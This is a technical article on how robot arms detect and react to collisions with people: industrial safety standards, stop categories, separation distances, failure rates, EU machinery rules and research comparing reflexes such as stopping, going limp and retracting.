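The extra time could also let a reaction that reaches the motors after 10 ms, as in Wang's humanoid, begin just before the peak. It still wouldn't reduce the peak by much, but it could shorten the rest of the contact. Softer joints don't have the same benefit in a hard impact. When the group simulated head impacts with joints even more flexible than the DLR arm's, the contact force hardly changed, because the motors were already too loosely connected to contribute to the first peak.

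### Ending a push or a squeeze

After the first peak, a reflex can still greatly limit the force. Suppose a stiff arm is pressing someone's hand against a table at 5 cm per second. With the hand's stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the force rises by almost 4 newtons every millisecond and, without a reflex, would pass 370 newtons in a tenth of a second. If a reflex triggers at 30 newtons and the arm then slows evenly to a stop over 20 ms, it moves only another half a millimetre, and the force reaches about 68 newtons.

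At 0.5 metres per second, the same braking takes 200 ms and the arm travels 5 cm before it stops, which is more than the thickness of a hand. A low speed before contact therefore reduces the first peak and gives the reflex enough room to work afterwards.

The 2009 study has a similar result for heavier robots. It simulated robots hitting the upper jaw of a person whose head was trapped, with each robot braking as hard as it could after the collision. At 1 metre per second, the force from the DLR arm reached 600 newtons, just below the 660 at which the study assumed the bone would break. At 2 metres per second, the force reached 1,200 newtons for the DLR arm, 5,100 for the KR6 and 23,600 for the KR500, so braking after contact was not enough to make the heavy robots safe at that speed.

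A light, slow arm can also exert a very large force at the hand when it is almost straight. In that position, the force has little leverage on the joints, so it can become dangerous while the joint torque is still too small to cross the detection threshold.

Haddadin and colleagues calculated what would happen if such an arm straightened against someone's trapped upper jaw. Without collision detection, a rigid arm could break the bone even when it was more than 27 cm short of fully straight. With a detection threshold of 10 per cent of maximum torque, it could do so only within about 2 cm of fully straight. They then simulated the real arm, including its flexible joints, at its full joint speed of 120 degrees per second and with a threshold of 2 per cent. The reflex kept the force too low to break the bone, even with the head only 16 mm from the arm's fully straight position.

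The simulated arm's reflex set a new target 5 cm short of the straightened position, which made the arm back away from the head.

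## Safety stops as certified functions, 1980s to 2025

The DLR arm's reflexes worked well in the laboratory, but the people who run a factory also need to know how often they would fail over years of use, with worn cables, new tools and no researchers watching the signals. Functional safety, the engineering discipline that deals with this, treats an automatic stop as a safety function that must work when needed and has a stated failure rate. Factory stops are often slower than the reflexes in research papers, but engineers can show how likely the stops are to fail.

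### From fences to shared workspaces

In the 1980s an industrial robot typically worked behind a fence, and a switch stopped it when someone opened the gate. This simple reflex works well because the switch only has to detect an open gate, not a person, and the fence stands far enough away for the robot to stop before anyone reaches it. But people have to go inside to repair the robot or teach it a new movement, and a fence rules out jobs in which a worker hands the robot a part every half-minute.

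The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its first safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 1992. The 2006 edition allowed people to work next to a moving robot if it met one of three limits: a speed of 0.25 metres per second, a power of 80 watts or a static force of 150 newtons. The speed limit alone was a poor safeguard, because in an impact model for a trapped hand, a 2,350 kg KUKA robot moving at that speed would still exert almost 3,000 newtons on the hand.

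Since 2011 the standard has had two parts, one for the robot's manufacturer and one for the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a workplace. ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), added guidance on how people and robots can share a workspace. It lists four methods, which a designer can combine.

| Method | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Safety-rated monitored stop | Stands still while a person is in the shared space |
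| Hand guiding | Moves only as a person steers it by hand |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Slows or stops so that it is at rest before a person can reach it |
| Power and force limiting | May touch a person, but keeps force and pressure below set limits |

The first method works like the fence and gate but uses sensors instead. The last two depend more on reflexes, because the robot keeps working by itself while people are nearby.

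### The 2025 revision

ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) divides robots into two classes for functional safety and adds a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert. It also adds cybersecurity requirements, which makes sense because an intruder who can raise a speed limit can make a stop useless without touching the robot.

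Part 1 includes functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance, and a binding annex on how to measure both. Such a function keeps the robot slow enough to stop within the set distance, much as Newman's subgoals did in 1987.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066. Neither Part 1 nor Part 2 still uses the term "collaborative robot", because ISO considers that only an application can be collaborative. An application includes the gripper, the workpiece and the program as well as the arm. An arm that is harmless with a cardboard box can be deadly with a knife, so a safety label on the arm alone would be misleading. Hoffmann (2024), in the university lecture slides *Humanoid robots*, likewise concludes that an industrial robot is an incomplete machine that nobody can certify as safe in every context.

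ISO last confirmed ISO/TS 15066 in 2022, and in mid-2026 still listed it as current but due for revision. Much the same guidance is therefore available in two places, and the newer text is the better one to follow.

The revision still covers only industrial workplaces, where the people near the robot are working adults. ISO excludes consumer products, healthcare and service robots that the public can approach. Part 2 also excludes the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. The delivery robot in the hospital corridor would need other standards, and so would a humanoid that may fall over when it stops.

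### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once, and on most robot arms mechanical brakes then clamp the joints. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the arm to rest under control and then lose power. In a category 2 stop, the motors also bring the arm to rest under control, but they keep their power and hold the arm in place.

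Category 0 depends on the fewest working parts, since it needs neither a motor nor a computer. However, the arm may leave its planned path as it stops, and the hard braking wears out the brakes. Category 1 usually keeps the arm on its path. Category 2 lets work resume fastest, but a fault could set the powered arm moving again. Similarly, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a new law on machinery, normally requires a machine to cut the energy to its motors after stopping. If the machine needs to keep the energy on, it must monitor and maintain the standstill.

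No comparable categories exist for giving way to a person or retreating. One reason is that standstill is usually a safe state for a fixed arm, meaning one it can hold without endangering anyone. Retreating requires information about where the person is or which way they are pushing, which stopping does not, and the arm may back into someone else.

A stop can also happen by default. In a typical safety circuit, the motors have power only while the circuit carries a signal that all is well. If a cable breaks or a power supply fails, the signal disappears and the robot stops. A retreat needs powered motors and a working controller, so the same fault would probably prevent it. Stops are also easier to test. A tester can trigger one at full speed with the heaviest load and measure how far the arm travels, while a test of retreating would have to cover many combinations of posture, contact point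 and surroundings.

These are good reasons to make stopping the default, but a stopped robot is still unsafe for someone whose hand is under its arm. Both parts of ISO 10218 include requirements for moving a robot without drive power, which can help people free someone who is trapped. The EU regulation requires an emergency stop to trigger or permit "certain safeguard movements" where necessary. A robot could therefore move to release someone, but the designer has to show that the movement is safe.

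### Speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring uses the same idea as Newman's arrest point but also allows for a person who keeps walking. The robot has to start stopping when the distance to the nearest person falls to the protective separation distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

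S_h is the distance the person covers before the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that gets closer before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the standards usually assume when nobody measures it. The robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds. Reach and sensor error together add 0.2 metres. The table shows the result and how it would change if a reflex cut the reaction time to 1 millisecond.

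| Part of the distance | Calculation at 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m | 0.48 m |
| Robot reacting | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m | 0.001 m |
| Robot braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Reach and sensor error | | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | | **1.09 m** | **0.83 m** |

A reflex a hundred times as fast shortens the distance by only about a quarter, because the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. Halving the braking time would shorten it more, by about 31 cm. Halving the robot's speed with the same brakes would shorten it by 40 cm, since a slower robot covers less ground and stops sooner.

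Reacting faster helps much more if the system is slow to begin with. Every tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the required distance, so a camera system that takes half a second to react needs 2.13 metres. According to Hoffmann, the reaction time has to include detecting the person, processing the signal and triggering the stop. A robot's advertised reaction time may cover only the last of these.

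The braking time, like the braking rate in Newman's calculation, has to match the arm's posture and load. If a designer measures it with an empty gripper and the robot then lifts castings, the calculated distance will be wrong.

The sensors also affect the distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* treats the robot's position error, typically 0.1 mm, as negligible, but a laser scanner's error in locating a person is too large to ignore. A scanner near the floor detects legs, and an outstretched hand may be well ahead of them, so designers commonly allow at least 0.85 metres for the difference. This would raise the distance in the example from 1.09 to at least 1.74 metres. In a case study by Hoffmann's group, the formula gave 1.17 metres, but the system measured the distance from the robot's base. The group therefore had to add the arm's full reach of 0.8 metres, for a total of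 1.97 metres.

*Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes the function as performed by external observer systems built into the workplace. The stop therefore depends on the sensor, the computer that interprets its signal and the connection to the robot, as well as the robot itself.

### Power and force limiting

In the example, the robot would have to stop whenever someone came within about a metre. That is impractical if the person has to hand it a screw every few seconds. Power and force limiting lets the robot and the person touch, as long as the contact stays below the limits for each part of the body.

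ISO/TS 15066 limits the force on a trapped hand to 140 newtons and on the face to 65 newtons. The limits are twice as high for most short blows to a body part that is free to move, but not for blows to the face.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small metal probe with rounded edges against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person first felt pain. The force limits come from a review of earlier injury research and are meant to prevent anything worse than very minor harm, such as a bruise.

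Tests on healthy volunteers who expect to feel pressure are a reasonable basis for a factory standard, but a weak one for protecting children or frail people. According to ISO/TS 15066, its values are expected to change in later editions. In the 2025 edition, the annex on separation distances is binding, while the annex on contact limits is for information only.

To check an application, a tester lets the robot run its normal program into a measuring device placed where the robot could hit someone. The device contains a force sensor, a spring about as stiff as the body part that could be hit, and a rubber layer in place of soft tissue. A pressure-sensitive film on top records how the force spreads. The tester repeats this wherever the risk assessment identified possible contact.

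The film is needed because the same force can produce very different pressures. A force of 140 newtons produces 28 newtons per square centimetre through a rounded pad with an area of 5 square centimetres, and 700 through a screw head of 0.2 square centimetres. The limits for the hand are roughly 200 to 300, so the same arm could pass with one gripper and fail with another.

When the device represents a trapped hand, testers usually treat the first half-second as a blow and apply a limit of 280 newtons, then a limit of 140 newtons after that. In the impact model, the DLR arm moving at 0.5 metres per second produced a peak of 274 newtons on a trapped hand, so its low speed and mass would keep it just under the first limit. To meet the second, it would need a reflex that brings the force down to 140 newtons within half a second. Most of the reflexes in the earlier experiments were easily fast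 enough, but the reaction must also release the pressure, and an arm that stops and holds its position could still fail.

### Dangerous failures per hour

Newman's guarantee depended on the computer, the sensors and the brakes working. The standard ISO 13849-1 defines performance levels, which set numerical limits on how often the equipment behind a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves the function unable to work when someone needs it.

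| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The previous edition of ISO 10218 generally required level d with a "category 3" structure, as Hoffmann notes. Category 3 means that no single fault may disable the safety function, and it is unrelated to the stop categories. The 2025 edition of Part 2 has a binding annex on the performance that safety functions need.

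Dangerous failures at level d are very rare for one robot but less so across many. If 10,000 robots each run 5,000 hours a year, they run 50 million hours in total, and a level d function would fail dangerously on 5 to 50 of them each year. Most of these failures would probably hurt nobody, because an injury requires a person to be in the robot's way before someone finds the fault.

Engineers usually reach such low rates with two channels, each able to stop the robot without the other. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour) and a daily test finds any fault. Both channels then fail only if the second breaks down within 24 hours of the first, which happens at a rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 24 × 10⁻⁵, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the channels went untested for a year, the rate could rise to almost 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is too high for level d.

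The larger problem is a fault that disables both channels at once, such as water in a shared connector or a mistake in software that both use. If only 2 per cent of a channel's failures are of this kind, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, about forty times as much as the separate failures. A second channel is therefore most useful if it shares as little as possible with the first.

Two channels also fail about twice as often as one. ISO/TS 15066 requires a protective stop after any detected failure in the safety-related controls, so the second channel adds reliability but also causes more stops when nobody is in danger.

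Manufacturers can build touch sensing to these standards. Hoffmann's example is Airskin, a two-channel, pressure-sensitive robot covering that meets level e. That rating applies only to touches on the covering, not to contact with a bare gripper.

### When working equipment misses a person

A performance level covers equipment failures, but a camera system that is working perfectly can still fail to detect someone. Suppose it misses 1 approach in 10,000, and people approach the robot 100 times an hour. It will miss one approach every 100 hours on average, or one every two and a half weeks if the robot runs 40 hours a week. That rate, 10⁻² per hour, is 10,000 times the upper limit of level d, even if all the hardware meets level d.

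This ratio exaggerates the difference, because a missed detection affects one approach, while a breakdown leaves every approach unprotected until someone finds it. If breakdowns occur at the upper limit for level d and each stays hidden for an eight-hour shift, each affects 800 approaches. That averages 0.0008 unprotected approaches per hour, compared with 0.01 from missed detections. If each breakdown stays hidden for 100 hours, the two figures are equal. A designer therefore has to control both, and improving the camera's detection rate can matter more than improving the electronics further.

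Redundancy helps less with missed detections. Two cameras running the same software may both miss a person in dark clothes against a dark floor. Poor light or a box in front of the person affects all thirty images that one camera takes in a second, so the chance of missing the person in every image is much higher than if the misses were independent. A camera and a laser scanner make a better pair, as long as they don't fail in the same conditions.

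Hoffmann warns that deep learning systems that work 99.9 per cent of the time are not good enough for this purpose. If that figure referred to approaches, the robot in the example would miss one every ten hours. Hoffmann also asks what performance level one could give an Intel RealSense depth camera or OpenPose, a program that locates people's joints in images. Both are popular in research, but a good average result in a paper does not establish a performance level.

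To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses no more than 1 approach in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 approaches in a row without a miss. For the miss rate in the example to fall to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the system could miss no more than 1 approach in 100 million, and testers would need about 300 million in a row without a miss. The test approaches would also have to resemble those in the workplace, including approaches by people who crouch, carry boxes or come in from behind a pillar.

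### The cost of false stops

A more sensitive detector causes more false stops, and the lost time adds up quickly. A robot that stops 20 times an hour for 10 seconds each time loses 5.6 per cent of its working time. If someone has to walk over and restart it after each stop, which might take a minute, it loses a third.

Whether someone has to restart a stopped robot depends on why it stopped. The EU regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself if this creates no hazard, so a robot can resume once a person has walked away. After a detected fault in the safety controls, ISO/TS 15066 requires a deliberate restart with the operator outside the shared workspace.

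Robots also lose time when they slow down for people. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that factories typically set one constant speed, low enough for the worst possible collision at that workplace. Its framework instead locates people with deep learning and lets the robot move faster when everyone is far away. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* aims to save time by telling people apart from machines such as automated vehicles. Both ideas are sensible, but they make detection errors more dangerous. If the system overlooks someone or classifies a person as a vehicle, the robot may hit them at a speed the fixed limit would not have allowed.

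A manager under pressure to meet a production target may choose the simpler solution of reducing the separation distance, say from 1.09 to 0.8 metres in the earlier example. The robot will stop for fewer passers-by, and usually nothing bad will happen, because few people walk straight at it. But if someone does, and reach and sensor error are both as large as the calculation allows for, the robot will still be moving at about 0.5 metres per second when it touches them.

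Workers also disable safeguards. A 2006 study for Germany's accident insurers estimated that people bypassed about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, at least some of the time. Most of these machines were not robots, but workers have much the same motive to bypass a robot's sensor if it keeps interrupting their work.

The rules are meant to make tampering with safety functions harder. ISO/TS 15066 requires a password or similar protection for safety settings, and an identifier, such as a checksum, that reveals changes. The EU regulation requires that protective devices not be easy to bypass and that, where possible, they allow essential maintenance without being disabled.

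Some work requires switching off a safeguard. The regulation then normally requires a special mode that allows hazardous movements only under reduced-risk conditions and while someone holds down a control. This is better than taping over a sensor. But a password won't stop a manager who knows it, so reducing false stops is probably the most effective protection against tampering.

### Safety functions that learn

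The EU regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 machinery directive. Unlike ISO's standards, which are voluntary, it binds anyone who sells machinery in the EU. It has specific rules for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a robot could learn a faster way to pack a box, but it could not learn to shorten its separation distance, even if the last thousand people had stopped in time.

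The regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software-based safety systems in these machines have to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer has to make it possible to keep the data for a year. These records could help investigators find out whether a system failed to detect someone or detected them too late.

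According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components that learn and learning systems that perform safety functions in a machine. But manufacturers can assess their own ordinary devices for detecting people if they follow a suitable harmonised standard, one that the EU recognises for this purpose.

The boundary between the two is unclear for a common type of system, a neural network that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes. Its behaviour comes from machine learning but doesn't evolve after the sale, and the regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". Treating such a network as an ordinary sensor would be risky, because freezing it prevents new errors from developing but doesn't correct its existing failures to detect people.

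EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act into the machinery regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them.

The UK government expects few machines to count as high-risk for now, according to a memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). A machine qualifies only if its AI performs a safety function or could endanger people if it fails, and if the product belongs to a category for which the regulation provides outside assessment. Software that only makes a robot work faster wouldn't qualify, but a learned system that decides when the robot must stop for a person could.

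## Stopping, yielding or withdrawing after contact, 2017 to 2026

Stopping is a good reaction when a robot arm comes down on a hand in the air, because the hand bounces away. If the hand is resting on a table, an arm that stops keeps it trapped.

According to Vorndamme and colleagues, stopping is the only reaction to a collision that safety standards provide for. They argue that most real injuries come from the crushing that follows the first impact, and that a fast stop keeps the crushing from getting worse but doesn't necessarily end it. They count a contact as clamping once it lasts longer than half a second.

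An arm that controls the torque of its motors has other options, each with its own hazard.

| Reaction | What the arm does | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Holds the position where it detected the contact | Keeps a trapped hand trapped |
| Go limp | Carries only its own weight, so that a person can push it aside | Tilts its load, or sinks if the controller has the wrong weight for it |
| Follow the push | Drives in the direction of the push, faster if the push is harder | Moves off fast enough to hurt someone else |
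| Retract | Moves a set distance away from the contact | Backs into whatever is behind it |

Going limp depends on a correct model of the load. In the 2017 survey's test, a 2.4 kg load was missing from the controller's model. With that error, an arm that goes limp above a trapped hand will sink and press on the hand with roughly the weight of the load.

Any reaction that moves the arm can also spill a hot drink it is holding. In a cup 8 cm across, filled to 1 cm below the rim, coffee reaches the rim if the cup tilts by about 14 degrees or accelerates sideways at a steady 2.5 metres per second squared. To avoid exceeding that acceleration, an arm would need to take at least 80 ms to reach a retraction speed of 0.2 metres per second, and sloshing could still spill the coffee.

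### Nine reactions compared

Vorndamme's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) measured several of these hazards in 2022. TUM's *IROS 2022 Experiment Description* gives the results for a Franka Panda arm striking a fixed measuring device, which stood in for a body part that can't move away. Different springs and covers made the device behave like a stomach, a calf or a forehead. The group tried nine reactions at four speeds on each simulated body part and repeated each combination ten times, 1,080 collisions in all.

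The table shows five of the reactions at the highest speed, 0.25 metres per second. The ranges cover all three body parts.

| Reaction | Peak force on the forehead | Average force after half a second | Distance moved from the contact | Highest speed after contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 150 N | 49 to 54 N | 0.3 to 1.6 cm | 0 |
| Go limp | 144 N | About 1 N or less | 1.1 to 3.0 cm | 0.08 to 0.10 m/s |
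| Follow the push | 142 N | Less than 1 N | 6.3 to 7.1 cm | 0.41 to 0.76 m/s |
| Retract along the force | 143 N | Less than 1 N | 5.5 to 5.8 cm | 0.20 to 0.21 m/s |
| Stop for 0.1 s, then retract | 139 N | About 1 N or less | 3.5 to 3.9 cm | 0.03 to 0.14 m/s |

The peak forces hardly differ, because the first peak comes too soon for the motors to change it. At 0.15 metres per second, the peak on the forehead was 96 newtons when the arm stopped and 76 when it stopped and then retracted. The reactions can't explain this difference, because they are identical for the first tenth of a second and the peak is over by then. The other two reactions that combined a simple reaction with a later change also had lower peaks than the simple reactions they began with. The group designed all three combinations after seeing the earlier results, so something in the setup had probably changed between the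 two sets of tests.

After the peak, only the plain stop left the arm pressing hard, probably because the controller holds the arm at the position where it detected the contact, and by then the arm has already pushed into the body part. A faster arm pushes in further before the controller detects the contact. On the artificial calf, the remaining force rose from 4 newtons at 0.04 metres per second to 10, 23 and 54 newtons at successively higher speeds. A stop with a target position a few millimetres further back would probably leave the arm pressing less.

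Fifty newtons is about the weight of 5 kg and well below the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand. If the coefficient of friction is 0.4 on both sides of the hand, pulling it out takes about 40 newtons, which most adults could manage. Being trapped by this light arm at this speed would therefore be unpleasant but probably not dangerous. A heavier or faster arm could leave a much larger force on the hand, and an arm whose brakes have locked won't yield when someone pushes it.

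When the arm followed the push, it released the hand but moved away at up to 0.76 metres per second, three times the speed at which it had arrived. Peak force in the simple impact model is proportional to speed, so someone behind the arm could be hit three times as hard as in the first impact. Going limp looks like the best compromise in these tests, because it left almost no force and the arm moved at most 3 cm, at no more than 0.1 metres per second.

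### Choosing a reaction by context

Vorndamme and colleagues later developed a framework for deciding which reactions are safe in a particular job. They define a reflex as changing or replacing the controller's commands only for a limited time after an unforeseen collision, so the design must also cover how the robot returns to work.

The right reflex depends on what the group calls the context. This includes whether the robot is moving empty-handed, carrying something, using a tool or working in deliberate contact with a person. It also includes how firmly the robot is holding an object, whether that object is sharp or has to stay upright, and whether the person can move away. The person's experience matters too, because a newcomer may react differently to a moving arm. A hot pan or a blade nearby makes any sideways movement riskier.

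The group sorts reactions by how much of the job survives:

- **Task-preserving** reactions keep the planned path but may change the timing. If the plan puts the hand at x(t) at time t, the reflex puts it at x(f(t)), where f always increases. With f(t) = t/2, the arm follows the same path at half speed.
- **Task-relaxing** reactions keep the plan in some directions and give way in others. An arm carrying a box can let someone push it sideways as it moves forward, but the same reaction could break a drill bit that is inside a hole.
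- **Task-abandoning** reactions drop the plan. They include retracting and going limp. The group also puts stopping here, because the robot then needs a signal from a person before it can finish.

In the group's design, light contact triggers one of the milder reactions, and hard or repeated contact makes the robot abandon the task. The engineer then has to show that each reaction is safe, using measurements chosen for each hazard.

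| Hazard | What the tester measures |
|---|---|
| Clamping | The force that remains after the impact |
| Torn skin | The remaining force, and how fast and far the arm slides across the skin |
| Stabbing | The remaining force, and how far the arm moves into the body |
| Cutting | The remaining force, and the arm's sideways speed |
| Dropped or spilled load | Acceleration and tilt |
| Second collision | The arm's speed and distance after contact, and the force of the second blow |

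To use the method, an engineer describes the job, lists the hazards and works out which contexts can occur. The engineer then chooses candidate reflexes, sets a limit for each measurement and tests every candidate in the worst case for each context. The robot may use only the reflexes that stay within all the limits, and it picks the one with the best overall safety results. If no reflex is safe for the current context, the robot stops before the collision.

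This helps considerably with certification. If every available reflex has passed the tests for its context, a poor choice among them wastes time but shouldn't hurt anyone. Even a learned policy could make the choice, although the group considers this incompatible with present safety standards if nothing restricts the policy's options. The argument holds only if the robot has identified the context correctly.

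### Moving a container of screws

Vorndamme and colleagues tried the method on a Franka arm that moves an open container of screws across a table. An experienced worker is nearby and doesn't intend to touch the robot. Four contexts can arise, because the arm may be empty or carrying the container, and the worker's hand may be free or trapped.

The group used the hand limits from ISO/TS 15066 for the forces. After a contact, the arm was allowed to move at most 10 cm, at no more than 0.25 metres per second, and the container was allowed to tilt by at most 10 degrees. The candidates were the nine reactions from 2022 and a new hybrid. The hybrid lets a person push the gripper in any direction but keeps it at the same angle, so the container stays upright.

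In one test, the arm came down on an artificial hand at 0.228 metres per second. Another used a 19 cm lever attached to the gripper, so that a collision twisted it. The third measured what happens when the arm escapes one collision by moving towards another person. The arm rose at 0.125 metres per second into a rigid bar, with an artificial hand below it and about 3.5 cm of room for the reflex.

Following the push failed because the arm moved so fast that it exceeded its own limits and shut down with an error before it reached the hand. A version that followed the push for 2 cm and then stopped reached the hand and kept pressing on it. Two of the retracting reflexes slightly exceeded the speed limit but stopped before the second collision. A third, which retracted directly along the force, hit the hand, but with a force within the limits.

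The group rejected the first four of these reflexes and judged the other six suitable for a collision with an empty gripper. Stopping and going limp did best. When the gripper held an object, a reflex that makes the arm feel lighter allowed too much tilt, while the hybrid kept the angle almost constant.

The stop kept the force within the standard's limits, although the group had named clamping as the main weakness of stopping. This fits the 2022 results, in which the same type of arm left about 50 newtons on the device at a slightly higher speed. For a light arm at this speed, the case for going limp is therefore that it frees the hand more easily.

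Other results depend on limits that the group set from experience because it lacked injury data. The two rejected retracting reflexes might have passed if the speed limit had been slightly above 0.25 metres per second. The group also set no special limit on acceleration, because screws don't spill the way coffee does. A robot that serves drinks would need new tests, and possibly a gentler reflex.

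### When the robot gets the context wrong

The framework assumes that one robot shares its workspace with one person, and that they touch unexpectedly in only one place at a time. It describes the person by whether the contact was intentional, how freely the person can move and how experienced they are, which gives 12 combinations for one person and 144 for two. Vorndamme and colleagues say that workplaces where two people share the robot's space are uncommon. That may be true of small workbenches, but people often share a family kitchen.

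They defend the limit of one contact by pointing out that two collisions almost never begin at the same instant. If the robot responds to the first in a way that makes any further collision safe, it will handle the second too. This argument works well when someone bumps into an arm that is already backing away slowly. It works less well for clamping, because a person with one hand trapped will probably grab the arm with the other.

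Suppose the trapped hand pushes up on the gripper with 50 newtons while the free hand pulls it sideways with 50. An arm that treats this as one contact calculates a single force of about 71 newtons at 45 degrees. If it retracts along that force, it drags the gripper sideways across the trapped hand as it lifts, which could tear the skin. An arm that goes limp also responds to both forces, but it stops moving soon after the person stops pushing and pulling.

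The group also assumes that the context is known, either because the workplace guarantees it or because sensors can identify it reliably enough for a safety function. For example, a barrier that keeps hands away from the table can rule out clamping without any sensor. In open workplaces, the robot may have to recognise whether a hand is free, and the group acknowledges that some of the perception needed is beyond current technology.

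Suppose a robot stops when it touches a free hand and goes limp when it traps one, but mistakes one trapped hand in 100 for a free one. It would then stop and leave that hand trapped under the arm. A robot that always went limp couldn't make this mistake, and in the tests with an empty gripper, going limp was suitable for both free and trapped hands. Recognising the context is therefore most useful when going limp is dangerous, for instance when the robot is holding a knife.

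When a robot's work involves pressing on things, the force of that work can also look like a collision. If the robot wipes a table with a steady 10 newtons and its reflex triggers at 15, another 5 newtons in the same direction will set it off. A higher threshold would again miss more light contacts with people. The group says the robot can tell these forces apart only if it has a very accurate model of the work or if the collision is much more forceful than the work.

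After a reflex, the robot waits for a signal and then retraces its movements to the place where the collision happened. The path is probably clear because the robot has just travelled through it. That assumption is reasonable around furniture, but a person may have stepped into the path during the wait. The group also leaves out injuries caused by the person's own reaction, such as jumping back and falling over a box, because the robot can't directly control them. A sudden retraction could still make such a fall more likely.

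### Switching in under a tenth of a millisecond

Most of these reflexes require the arm to change controllers during a collision. Many laboratories use ROS 2, a free software toolkit for robots, whose standard control package stops the arm before switching controllers. Škerlj and Haddadin built a much faster replacement in 2026.

They had traced the delay in their earlier software to communication channels that it set up during the switch. The new version sets up every controller and channel when the robot starts, so it can trigger a reflex just by changing which controller supplies the motor commands.

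They measured the delay between the software's request for a switch and the first appearance of the new controller's commands in the loop that drives the arm, repeating the test 100 times for each of three versions. The delay averaged 210 ms with the standard package, 1.8 ms with their earlier version and 0.01 ms with the new one. The slowest switch in the new version took less than 0.1 ms. This is strong evidence that the software is fast, but the measurements don't include the time needed to detect a contact.

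In a slow squeeze at 5 cm per second, the force on a trapped hand rises by almost 4 newtons every millisecond. A delay of 210 ms could add nearly 800 newtons if nothing gave way, while 1.8 ms adds about 7 newtons and 0.01 ms adds 0.04. The earlier version therefore already provided most of the safety benefit. The arm also accepts new commands only once per millisecond, so even an instant switch may have to wait for the next cycle.

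In the collision tests, the arm hit a rigid surface at between 0.09 and 0.26 metres per second and then went limp. The reflex came too late to reduce the first peak in force, but it relieved the force in 122 ms on average, well within the half-second that Vorndamme and colleagues use to define clamping. Škerlj and Haddadin ran these collisions only with the new software, and the surface didn't imitate a body part, so the tests can't show how many injuries the faster switch would prevent.

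In all 70 tests at the limits of joint position, the reflex stopped the arm before the manufacturer's built-in safety stop could lock the brakes. The arm needed an average of 0.082 radians to stop, and the group had left a margin of 0.2 radians. The built-in stop didn't trip in the collision tests either. Keeping the brakes open is useful if someone's hand is under the arm. But research software has no stated failure rate, so the built-in stop should stay active in case the reflex fails.

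The waiting arm restarts when pushed with more than 10 newtons, a rule that needs care near people. Someone trying to pull a sleeve out of the gripper can easily push that hard without meaning to restart the arm.

### Robots that signal pain

Some designers trigger reflexes with a signal they compare to pain. Pain warns people of damage to their own bodies, so a robot that copies this mechanism will by default protect itself rather than the people near it.

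Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, observe that researchers had done a great deal for human safety but little for the robot's own. They suggest that better reflexes may help people as well. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain* also presents the work as a way to keep robots from hurting themselves.

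Their software simulates a skin 2 cm thick, with three layers full of artificial nerve cells. An object that presses deeper activates more cells, and the lower layers contain more cells per volume, so the signal grows faster as the object sinks in. The cells also respond to speed, pressure and repeated contact. The software sorts the result into four levels, each with its own reaction:

| Level | Reaction |
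|---|---|
| No pain, including soft contact | Resist the push and carry on with the task |
| Light | Retract smoothly, then return after the contact ends |
| Moderate | Retract faster and further |
| Severe | Go limp, with extra damping to slow the arm |

The last reaction would suit a person with a trapped hand, because they could push the arm away. But the level depends on possible damage to the robot. An arm that is slowly squeezing someone against a cupboard may register only a soft contact, and it would then resist the person's attempts to push it off. Kuehn and Haddadin tested the system on a KUKA lightweight arm in simulated and real collisions. The real tests used a sensor at the end of the arm, so a blow to the elbow would have given no pain signal.

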